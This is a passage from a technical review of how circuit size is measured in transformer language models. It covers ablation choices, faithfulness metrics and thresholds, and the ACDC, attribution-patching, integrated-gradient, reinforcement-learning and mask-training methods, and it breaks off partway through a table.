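An attention head and an MLP each count as one node, but in GPT-2 Small an MLP has 24 times as many weights as a head. This matters for behaviours that rely on MLPs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how four models tell whether a sentence calls for a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should lead to a word like "doctor", and "The victim was blinded by the" to a word like "light". The most important components were mostly MLPs, so counting only heads would miss most of the mechanism.

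Counting finer units changes the number again. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) counts neurons, and each circuit has to work on only one prompt, in the style of a simple children's story. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reach 95% faithfulness, but this can't be compared directly with the IOI circuit's 26 heads.

Other researchers count features, which they get by training an extra network (a sparse autoencoder) to rewrite activations as combinations of a few simpler signals. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes feature circuits for sentences that stay ambiguous until late in the sentence. One circuit, in Google's Gemma model, had a faithfulness of only 0.07, probably because the full mechanism uses many more features than the circuit included.

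Percentages make it easier to compare models of different sizes, but the same percentage of a larger model is more edges to understand. Five per cent of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges is about 1,600 edges. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with 386,713 edges, it is about 19,300.

The unit that researchers report may also differ from the one they test. A circuit's size in edges means little unless the test cuts every edge that the count leaves out, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that most studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges, so a circuit that lists one of them may be tested with the other 408 intact. On five Pythia models (an open family of language models), keeping all the outgoing edges raised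 a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

Some tests also leave certain components running whether or not they are in the circuit. Wang and colleagues did this with the MLPs when testing their IOI circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* did it with the features of the embedding and the first layer in its tests on a Pythia model. To know how large the mechanism is, a reader has to add these components to the count.

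### The ablation

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what it does on every input, so a circuit may need extra components to keep the network working normally. Mean ablation and interchange ablation remove only what varies between prompts. As Miller and colleagues note, this lets researchers isolate a narrow task and ignore general work such as processing grammar. The circuit also tends to be smaller, because the general work still happens outside it.

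For interchange ablation, researchers pair each normal prompt, called clean, with a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which components the circuit must include. For IOI, the corrupted prompt could contain three different names, or it could repeat the other name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If it repeats the other name, a component that only detects that some name has occurred twice does the same thing on both prompts, so the circuit can leave it out without losing faithfulness. If the corrupted prompt has three different names, the circuit may have to include that component.

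The direction of the ablation can make an even bigger difference. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) run the network on the clean prompt and replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with corrupted ones. Punzo and colleagues describe the reverse, running the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean activations on the circuit's edges. Miller and colleagues warn that restoring activations lets information from the clean prompt flow through edges outside the circuit, since a component that receives a restored signal affects everything that reads from it.

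The two directions can give very different results for the same edges. One example is the set of 157 edges that lead directly into GPT-2 Small's final logits. If we run a corrupted prompt and restore the values that these edges carry on the clean prompt, the logits receive exactly what they would on the clean prompt, so the output is perfect on any task. If we instead run the clean prompt and corrupt all the other edges, the heads and MLPs receive only corrupted inputs and send corrupted values to the logits, so the same 157 edges have a faithfulness of about 0. With the first test, no task in GPT-2 Small would need more than 157 edges, and we would learn nothing from the circuit about how the model does the task.

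### The behavioural metric

Accuracy is a lenient metric because it records only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On IOI, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 on every sentence would have perfect accuracy, but only 14% of GPT-2 Small's average difference. Punzo and colleagues found that in Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, the circuit that recovered 85% of the logit-based score had an accuracy of 97%. If they had required 85% accuracy instead, a smaller circuit would probably have been enough.

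KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues use, compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to every possible next token. It is zero only if they all match. Logit difference usually involves just two tokens, so a circuit that keeps "John" well ahead of "Mary" could score perfectly even if it made "the" the most likely next word, an error that KL divergence would penalise.

Many recent studies put the circuit's score on a scale between the corrupted and clean scores:

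F(k) = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Here k is the number of components in the circuit, and the clean and corrupted scores are the full network's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. F is 0 for an empty circuit, because the network then behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt, and 1 when the circuit is the whole network. If the score is KL divergence from the clean output, the clean score is 0, so F is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the corrupted prompt's.

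The corrupted score affects what a given percentage means. The IOI circuit's 87% is its logit difference divided by the model's (3.10/3.56). Suppose we instead use corrupted prompts that repeat the other name, and the model prefers the wrong answer on these by 3.56. If the circuit's score is still 3.10, F is 6.66/7.12, or 94%. A circuit with no preference between the names would have an F of 50%, even though it can't do the task at all.

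The order of averaging matters as well. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) defines F using scores for a whole dataset, whereas Kisako and colleagues calculate F for each prompt and then take the average. For example, a circuit might recover 3.6 of a gap of 4 between the clean and corrupted scores on one prompt, and 0.1 of a gap of 0.5 on another. Its F would be 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, which average to 0.55. Adding up the scores first would give an F of 3.7/4.5, or 0.82, so the circuit would pass an 80% threshold only under the whole-dataset definition.

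F can also go above 1 or below 0. It exceeds 1 when the components outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance, so that ablating them helps. One of the circuits in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* had an F of 3.48. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that F was especially erratic for single exam questions, where the clean and corrupted scores may be close together. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. A circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10, so its F was 2.15. This circuit would pass any threshold that sets only a minimum, even though it behaves quite differently from the model.

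Wu and Barez propose a measure that treats overshooting and undershooting alike, which we can write as

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1).

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is always between 0 and 1, and the marketing circuit scores 0 on it. Another of their circuits had an F of 1.32 and an NDF of 0.68, so it would pass an 80% threshold on F but fail it on NDF. I think NDF or something like it is better for measuring size, because faithfulness is supposed to mean matching the model. Averaging F over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, since a circuit with an F of 1.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest averages a perfect 1.

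### The prompts

A task such as IOI is defined only by the prompts that researchers write for it. Rai and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompts matters by writing 32 variants across four tasks, for instance by using three names instead of two, or the passive instead of the active. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, and 200 others to test it. They then tried each circuit on other variants of the same task, in up to three models. Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither.

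One of the tasks was entity binding, where each prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, then ends with a question about what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. So the size of "the entity binding circuit" depends on which positions the questions cover. Not all the failures were this large. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever a circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of the 86 one-way pairs may involve small differences.

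They also mixed two tasks in one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding. Each did badly on the other task. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 43% of its edges were in the addition circuit, and most of the rest were in the entity binding circuit. So a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms, in which case its size is not the size of either. These numbers also suggest that addition needs well under 5% of the edges, though the entity binding edges might be helping with addition.

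The prompts can also change the size of the recovered circuit even when there is no sign that the mechanism has changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens twice and has to continue the second copy. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and ran the search method of Conmy and colleagues 75 times across the five Pythia models. Rarer tokens consistently gave larger circuits. However, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Most of the extra edges for rare tokens were therefore unnecessary, and comparing sizes alone would have wrongly suggested that copying rare tokens requires a larger mechanism.

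#### Circuits for single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on every prompt in a set is faithful on any one of them, so the smallest circuit for one of those prompts can't be larger than the smallest circuit that works on all of them. Wu and Barez found that searches don't always find such small circuits. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 Small, circuits found from single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. They attribute the gap to noise in the estimates of how much each edge matters, and say this noise averages out over many prompts.

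One way to find a smaller circuit is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, find a circuit from each version, and keep whichever works best on the original. Researchers tried this with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The ordinary search needed about 200,000 edges (51.7% of the total) to reach an average NDF of 0.6, while the search with paraphrases needed only 5,000 (1.3%). The model, questions, metric and target were the same, so the ordinary search overestimated the size of the smallest circuit by a factor of at least 40.

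An NDF of 0.6 is a fairly low threshold, and the winning circuit doesn't have to work on any other wording of the question. There is some evidence that these circuits aren't just due to chance. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits from the different versions with a circuit from the whole dataset, and 66 edges appeared in all of them.

One can also build a circuit for a task from circuits for single prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) select the highest-scoring 1% to 30% of nodes for each prompt, then keep the nodes selected for at least a set share of prompts, called the consensus threshold. Lowering the threshold enlarges the circuit by adding nodes selected for only a few prompts, while raising it may leave a circuit too small to be sufficient for any prompt.

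#### Stability when the dataset changes

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from the problem that adding or removing a few prompts can change which components a search returns. Their method deletes each prompt at random with a fixed probability, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that the search selects in more than a share τ of the runs. If p is the probability of deleting a prompt, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that these components would stay in the circuit after any r additions, removals or substitutions, where

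r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, r is 1 when p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Deleting more prompts gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less data for the search.

The stable circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the ordinary search needed 30% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, and the stable version needed 12.9%. When Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on a different distribution of IOI prompts, the figures rose to 80% and 48.7%. The circuit found by hand has about 3% of the edges. All these figures are for the same task in the same model, and much of the difference comes from what each study required of the circuit.

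The guarantee covers stability, not necessity, because a search could select the same unnecessary edge in every run. Circuits can also be stable. When Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three different sets of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. All their prompts followed one template, which probably increased the overlap. They had also kept only the pairs of prompts that the model handled correctly, about half of the total. This is standard practice, but it means that the circuit's size applies only to prompts on which the model succeeds.

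### The faithfulness threshold

Suppose a search ranks the edges of GPT-2 Small for some task, and we test the top 100, the top 200 and so on. The numbers below are invented. The clean score is 3.0 and the corrupted score is −1.0, so F = (circuit's score + 1) / 4.

| Edges (k) | Circuit score | F(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 2.48 | 0.87 |
| 800 | 2.60 | 0.90 |
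| 1,600 | 2.72 | 0.93 |
| 3,200 | 2.80 | 0.95 |

The circuit has 200 edges at a threshold of 80%, 800 at 90% and 3,200 at 95%. The last circuit is 16 times as large as the first, even though the network and the ranking are the same. The curve is steep at first and then nearly flat, and in the flat part a small change in the threshold changes the size a lot. The sizes are also only as precise as the steps between tests. The top 500 edges might already reach 90%, but we didn't test them.

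Real curves can dip as well as rise. A circuit might reach 90% at 800 edges and drop back to 88% at 1,000. Researchers usually report the first size that passes. That size is still a valid upper bound, but it may be partly due to luck.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Rai and colleagues describe 80% as usual, and Veloso and Schütze use it in *GKnow* (2026) for circuits that predict gendered words. Punzo and colleagues use 85%, which requires 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in their other three models. The choice can determine whether one model's circuit is smaller than another's. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), two models have circuits of the same size at 85%, but at 90% one needs 1,000 edges and the other needs 4,000.

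#### Fixed and adaptive size

Some researchers fix the circuit's size instead of choosing a threshold. Kisako and colleagues used both methods. They first took the top 2.5% of edges as the circuit for each of ten language and arithmetic tasks in Qwen3-8B. The circuits' faithfulness on their own tasks ranged from 0.57, for arithmetic written out in words, to 1.13, for choosing between "is" and "are". Because the researchers set the size themselves, it isn't evidence that the tasks have mechanisms of equal size, and if anything, the range in faithfulness suggests that they don't.

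Kisako and colleagues then used an adaptive size, the smallest set of top-ranked edges with a faithfulness above 0.85. At the fixed size, the circuits for converting expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" into words and back could also do some arithmetic, even though these tasks require no calculation. This ability was weaker at the adaptive size. The researchers think the fixed-size circuits contained edges that the conversion tasks didn't need. Their main conclusion, that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits, held at 2.5%, 5% and the adaptive size.

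Researchers also summarise the whole curve, commonly by the area under it or the area between it and 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) objects that both areas give the step from 1% to 2% of components the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly any ranking already does well. In the invented example, everything of interest happens in the first 10% of the edges, so the other 90% would dominate the total. These areas are useful for comparing search methods, but they don't give a circuit size. Publishing the curve, with sizes on a logarithmic scale, lets readers apply whatever threshold they like.

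### What a size claim has to state

"The circuit has 800 edges" is not a claim that anyone else can check. A complete version, for the invented example, might go like this:

*In GPT-2 Small, with separate query, key and value inputs (32,491 edges), a circuit of 800 edges reaches an F of 0.90. We ran clean prompts and replaced the activations on all other edges, at every token position, with their values on corrupted prompts containing three different names. No component outside the circuit was left running. The metric is the logit difference, averaged over 200 prompts before calculating F. These prompts use the same templates as the 600 we searched with, but different names, and we kept only those the model answers correctly. We ranked the edges once and tested sizes of 100, 200, 400 and so on, doubling up to 3,200.*

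The last sentence describes the search, which doesn't affect the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Readers need this description because 800 is an upper bound, and they should know how hard anyone tried to lower it. Sharing the list of edges and the prompts would help even more, since other researchers could then test the same circuit with a different ablation or threshold without repeating the search.

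## Finding a circuit by removing or ranking edges

The most direct way to look for a small circuit is to remove one edge at a time and run the network again after each removal. A much faster way is to estimate from a few runs how much every edge matters, then keep the edges with the highest estimates. With either method, if the resulting circuit passes a faithfulness test, its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. The two methods' bounds for the same behaviour can differ by a factor of more than twenty.

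### ACDC

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which automates the way researchers had been removing edges by hand. It needs a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a tolerance τ. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Put the nodes in order from output to input, so that the final logits come first.
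3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the value on the edge with its corrupted value, leave all earlier deletions in place, and run the network on the clean prompts.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full network's output and the new output. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

If G is the full graph, H the current subgraph and H′ the same subgraph without the edge, the rule is to delete the edge when

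KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

ACDC saves time by working backwards from the output. Once it has deleted every edge that leaves a head, nothing the head computes can reach the output, so ACDC can delete the edges into that head without testing them.

The tolerance τ limits how much a single deletion can raise the divergence, but these increases can add up. If ACDC deleted 30,000 edges and each deletion raised the divergence by just under 0.001, the total increase would be almost 30. In practice, many deletions have no effect and some lower the divergence. Still, τ doesn't limit the total increase, so researchers have to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

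#### A worked example

Suppose the output node has five incoming edges, a to e (the numbers here are invented). To give the right answer, the node needs a signal, which arrives if a is intact or if b and c are both intact. Without the signal, the divergence rises by 1.00. Edges d and e make small adjustments, and losing either one adds 0.03. With τ = 0.05, ACDC proceeds like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Decision |
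|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | Delete |
| b | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Keep |
| c | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Keep |
| d | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Delete |
| e | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Delete |

The result is a circuit of two edges, b and c, with a divergence of 0.06. That is already more than τ, although no single deletion broke the rule. Changing the order or the tolerance changes the size:

| Order of tests | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
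|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 2 edges (b, c) | 4 edges (b, c, d, e) |
| c, b, a, d, e | 1 edge (a) | 3 edges (a, d, e) |

A larger τ usually leaves fewer edges, but it can leave more. Suppose the node has only the edges a, b and c, and that b and c together carry the signal slightly less well than a, so that losing a adds 0.02 to the divergence. If ACDC tests a first with τ = 0.05, it deletes a and must then keep both b and c. With τ = 0.01, it keeps a and can then delete b and c without increasing the divergence. To find a small circuit, it therefore helps to try several tolerances and keep the smallest result that passes the faithfulness test.

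ACDC tests each edge only once, so it can keep an edge that later deletions make unnecessary. It also cannot remove two edges that cancel each other out if removing either one alone does harm, which is why one-at-a-time deletion got stuck on the toy network with v₄ and v₅.

#### Tolerance and order in real models

Conmy and colleagues normally tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. In one experiment, on a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, they got better results by taking the heads in increasing order. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so part of the difference between two recovered circuits can come from the numbering.

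The tolerance had a large effect on circuit size in a task where a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument. The model's graph has 1,377 edges. ACDC kept 258 of them at τ = 0.005, with a KL divergence of 0.33 from the full model, and 34 at τ = 0.095, with a divergence of 1.2. The 34-edge circuit has an average logit difference of −1.7, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average it scores a wrong name above the right one. It closely resembles a 37-edge circuit that other researchers had proposed after studying the model by hand, but that circuit does almost as badly, at −1.6. The 34 edges are therefore not an upper bound for any circuit that has to get the name right. A much more credible bound is 258, because the 258-edge circuit has a logit difference of 0.58.

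On IOI, a tolerance of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. At about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included heads that make the right answer less likely, which ACDC had missed at higher tolerances, and several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

### The first results and comparisons

The best-known result from 2023 is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand, which Conmy and colleagues represented with 262 edges. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

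This was good evidence that a program could do a slow part of the researchers' work. It is weaker as a measurement of size, because a circuit made up entirely of edges that people had already found can still include edges it doesn't need or leave out edges that the model relies on.

Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's components, and with HISP (head importance score for pruning), which ranks components using gradients. They varied each method's settings and scored how well it separated the edges of circuits that people had found by hand from all other edges. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score about 0.5.

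| Task and metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Python documentation, task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than, task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI, task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

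ACDC ranked first on all three tasks when it used KL divergence, but last on two of them when it used each task's own metric (a difference in logits or probabilities). The well-known 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the task metric with τ = 0.01585, so it shows ACDC's result at one good setting, on a task and metric where it did poorly over the whole range of settings. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) have since built MIB, a benchmark that compares such methods on four tasks and five models.

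These scores measure agreement with circuits that probably contain unnecessary edges. A method that found a smaller, equally faithful circuit could score lower for leaving those edges out, so the scores are a poor guide to which method gives the tightest bound on circuit size.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a forward pass (one run of the network on the prompts) for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effect of corrupting each edge. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives edge e the score

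score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is a metric such as logit difference. The derivative, or gradient, says how quickly L changes when the value on the edge changes slightly, starting from its clean value. Multiplying it by the whole change predicts the effect of replacing the clean value with the corrupted one. For example, if the value on an edge falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the predicted effect on L is −0.6. The prediction would be exact if L changed at the same rate all the way.

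EAP scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small with two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. This is possible because each input to a component is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so all the edges into that input share one gradient. The graph has only 445 separate inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits) and 157 components that write to them. Each edge's score is the product of the gradient at the input it enters and the change in the output of the component it leaves.

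KL divergence from the clean output doesn't work as the metric for EAP. It is at its minimum, zero, when the network runs normally, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues use the task metrics instead.

#### How good the estimates are

On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the actual effects of corrupting each edge. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the scores tended to be about twice as large as the effects. Yet EAP matched the hand-found circuits for IOI and Greater-Than better than ACDC did. Only on the documentation task did ACDC do better, with KL divergence. Syed and colleagues were surprised that an approximation could beat a method that uses the real effects.

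Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't give the smallest circuit, because each score measures the effect of deleting one edge from an otherwise intact network. In the worked example, removing edge a alone has no effect because b and c still carry the signal, and removing b or c alone has no effect because a still carries it. All three therefore have a true effect of zero, while d and e each have an effect of 0.03. A ranking would put d and e first, so a circuit built from it would need at least three edges to do the task, although edge a alone is enough. ACDC avoids this problem because it tests each edge with the edges it has already deleted still removed.

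For IOI, edges leaving the name movers had large scores, while edges leaving the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition had scores centred on zero. A short list of top edges may therefore include the last step of the mechanism but omit the steps that feed it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods also assume a circuit is the same at every token position. If a method sums an edge's scores over all positions, positive and negative scores can cancel, and an important edge can rank near the bottom.

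### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can be zero even at edges that matter a great deal. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads, with outputs x and y, feed an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the result is 1 when at least one of them is 1, so this is an OR gate. On the clean prompt both are 1, so the quantity inside ReLU is −1. Changing x slightly leaves that quantity negative and the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero, which researchers call saturation. HISP, which relies on gradients, found neither of the two heads. ACDC found one, because it deleted the first input it tested and then had to keep the other.

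Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov address saturation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with a method called EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It runs the network on several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs and averages the gradients:

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) × [the sum of ∂L/∂e over m blends].

The inputs are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and blend j is j/m of the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. With m = 5, the OR gate receives x = y = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradients for x and y are both 1 at the first two blends, where x + y is less than 1, and 0 at the other three. Each gradient averages 0.4, so x and y each have a score of −0.4. With many more blends, each score would approach −0.5, and their sum would approach −1, the full change in output from 1 to 0.

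Integrated gradients thus find both inputs to the OR gate, which is better if we want to know everything that can produce the behaviour. But the smallest faithful circuit needs only one of them. The two inputs have equal scores, so ranking gives no basis for choosing between them, and a circuit that includes both is one edge too large. Backup components in language models can cause the same problem.

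EAP-IG is still in use. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper about editing what language models know, uses it to find the relevant edges.

### Turning a ranking into a circuit

The simplest way to get a circuit of k edges is to keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores. This can leave a head with no incoming edges or no route to the output. A greedy method ensures that every node has a route to the output by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. With both methods, researchers then prune the dead ends, so the final circuit can have fewer than k edges.

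Pruning can remove an entire circuit. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used EAP to select IOI circuits with between 0.1% and 1% of GPT-2 Small's edges, or roughly 30 to 320. These circuits contained so many heads with no inputs that nothing was left after pruning, and faithfulness was 0. This shows that the top of EAP's list doesn't contain a working circuit, but a different set of 320 or fewer edges might still be enough for IOI.

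To estimate a circuit's size, researchers increase k until the circuit passes the faithfulness threshold, then count the edges left after pruning. Scoring errors can make this estimate too large, but never too small. Keeping more edges doesn't always help, because ranking by absolute score also includes edges that hurt performance.

Testing each circuit size takes only one more forward pass. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score the edges. With five blends, EAP-IG takes about five forward and five backward passes, plus the runs that record the clean and corrupted activations. Khadka measured between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes for ACDC on GPT-2 Small, depending on the behaviour. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so Syed and colleagues must be mistaken when they say that ACDC's passes grow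 exponentially with the number of nodes.

The two approaches can be combined. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the Python documentation task, then ran ACDC on the remaining edges. The resulting circuit matched the one found by hand better than the circuit from EAP alone did. Each edge that ACDC removes without failing the faithfulness test lowers the upper bound on the circuit's size, and searching a few thousand edges takes much less computation than searching the whole graph.

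### EAP-GP

Averaging over blends only partly solves saturation. For one edge in the IOI task, Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path between the two inputs, so those parts contribute almost nothing to the score except noise.

EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. It starts from the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. Like EAP-IG, it then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies by the total change in activation. That product estimates the change in the metric when the path is straight, but generally not when it curves, so the scores are better used to rank edges than to estimate their effects.

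Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on circuits with 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, about 812:

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP scores 17.7 percentage points higher than EAP-IG on IOI but only 2.2 points higher on Greater-Than, and it takes nearly five times as much computing time. The researchers compared circuits of the same size, so they measured how much faithfulness improved, not how many edges could be removed. At a threshold of 80%, the EAP-GP circuit gives an upper bound of about 812 edges for IOI, while the other two circuits of that size don't pass. When EAP-GP kept slightly more edges (2.8% of the total), its score on IOI fell, so even the improved ranking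 includes harmful edges among its top thousand.

### MechRL

Khadka (2026) took a different approach with MechRL, the program that cut the simple syllogism circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. MechRL starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cut every remaining edge out of one component. A single forward pass then measures the faithfulness f of the k edges that are left. The reward for a step is the change in

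w(1 − k/3000) − λ × max(0, target − f),

where w and λ are fixed weights. The first part rewards smaller circuits. The second penalises any shortfall from a target level of faithfulness, and λ is large enough that cutting edges is rarely worth falling below the target.

Khadka trained MechRL on four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task, then tested it on seven other behaviours. Brief further training on each new behaviour improved the circuits. Copies trained from scratch on each behaviour for more than twice as long still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. So some of what MechRL had learned about pruning carried over to new tasks.

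On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were also at least as faithful as the same number of top edges in EAP-IG's ranking, which it started from. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were not among those top edges, and deleting these lower-ranked edges made the circuit less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours.

But MechRL doesn't find the smallest circuits. Khadka ran all three methods on the same graph and looked for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, where faithfulness is based on KL divergence. These are the numbers of edges, with the better of two metrics for EAP-IG:

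| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | More than 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country from capital | None (best was 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |
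| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC's circuit was smaller than MechRL's on all nine behaviours where ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9. Part of the gap comes from MechRL's stricter targets. For example, its Greater-Than circuit has a faithfulness of 0.98, so it could probably lose more edges and stay above 0.9. ACDC's failure on the remaining behaviour may be weak evidence against the method, since Khadka tried only three tolerances and a smaller one might have worked.

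A MechRL search takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC. However, the further training adds about 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka doesn't claim that MechRL saves computing time overall.

A ranking can greatly overstate a circuit's size. For the simple syllogism, ACDC found a circuit of 108 edges, but EAP-IG didn't reach 0.9 with 3,000, which makes the mechanism look spread over much of the network. Khadka left out induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, because EAP-IG needed about 16,000 edges to produce a faithful circuit, and concluded that the circuit in GPT-2 Small is diffuse. That may be right, but EAP-IG overstated the size of the syllogism circuit at least 27-fold, so the induction circuit could also be far smaller than 16,000 edges.

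## Finding a circuit by training a mask

ACDC decides on one edge at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the network were intact. Researchers can also decide on all the components together. They give each component a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its signal gets through. They then adjust all the masks by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trained the network, while keeping the network's weights fixed. At the end, the components with masks near 1 make up the circuit.

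The earlier example shows why this can help. Its output node gets its signal from edge a alone or from b and c together. Suppose a, b and c now stand for the edges' masks, and the strength of the signal is a + b × c, up to a maximum of 1. If training lowers all three masks to 0.6, the strength is 0.96. Lowering a by a further 0.1 would weaken the signal by 0.1, but lowering b by the same amount would weaken it by only 0.06. Training therefore tends to keep a and remove b and c, which gives the smallest circuit.

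### The objective

Training looks for the masks that minimise

behavioural error + λ × number of components kept.

The behavioural error is usually the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked network and the full one. The penalty weight λ sets how much the error may increase in exchange for removing one more component.

Take two invented circuits. A has 200 edges and a divergence of 0.30, while B has 800 edges and a divergence of 0.12.

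| λ | Cost of A (0.30 + 200λ) | Cost of B (0.12 + 800λ) | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
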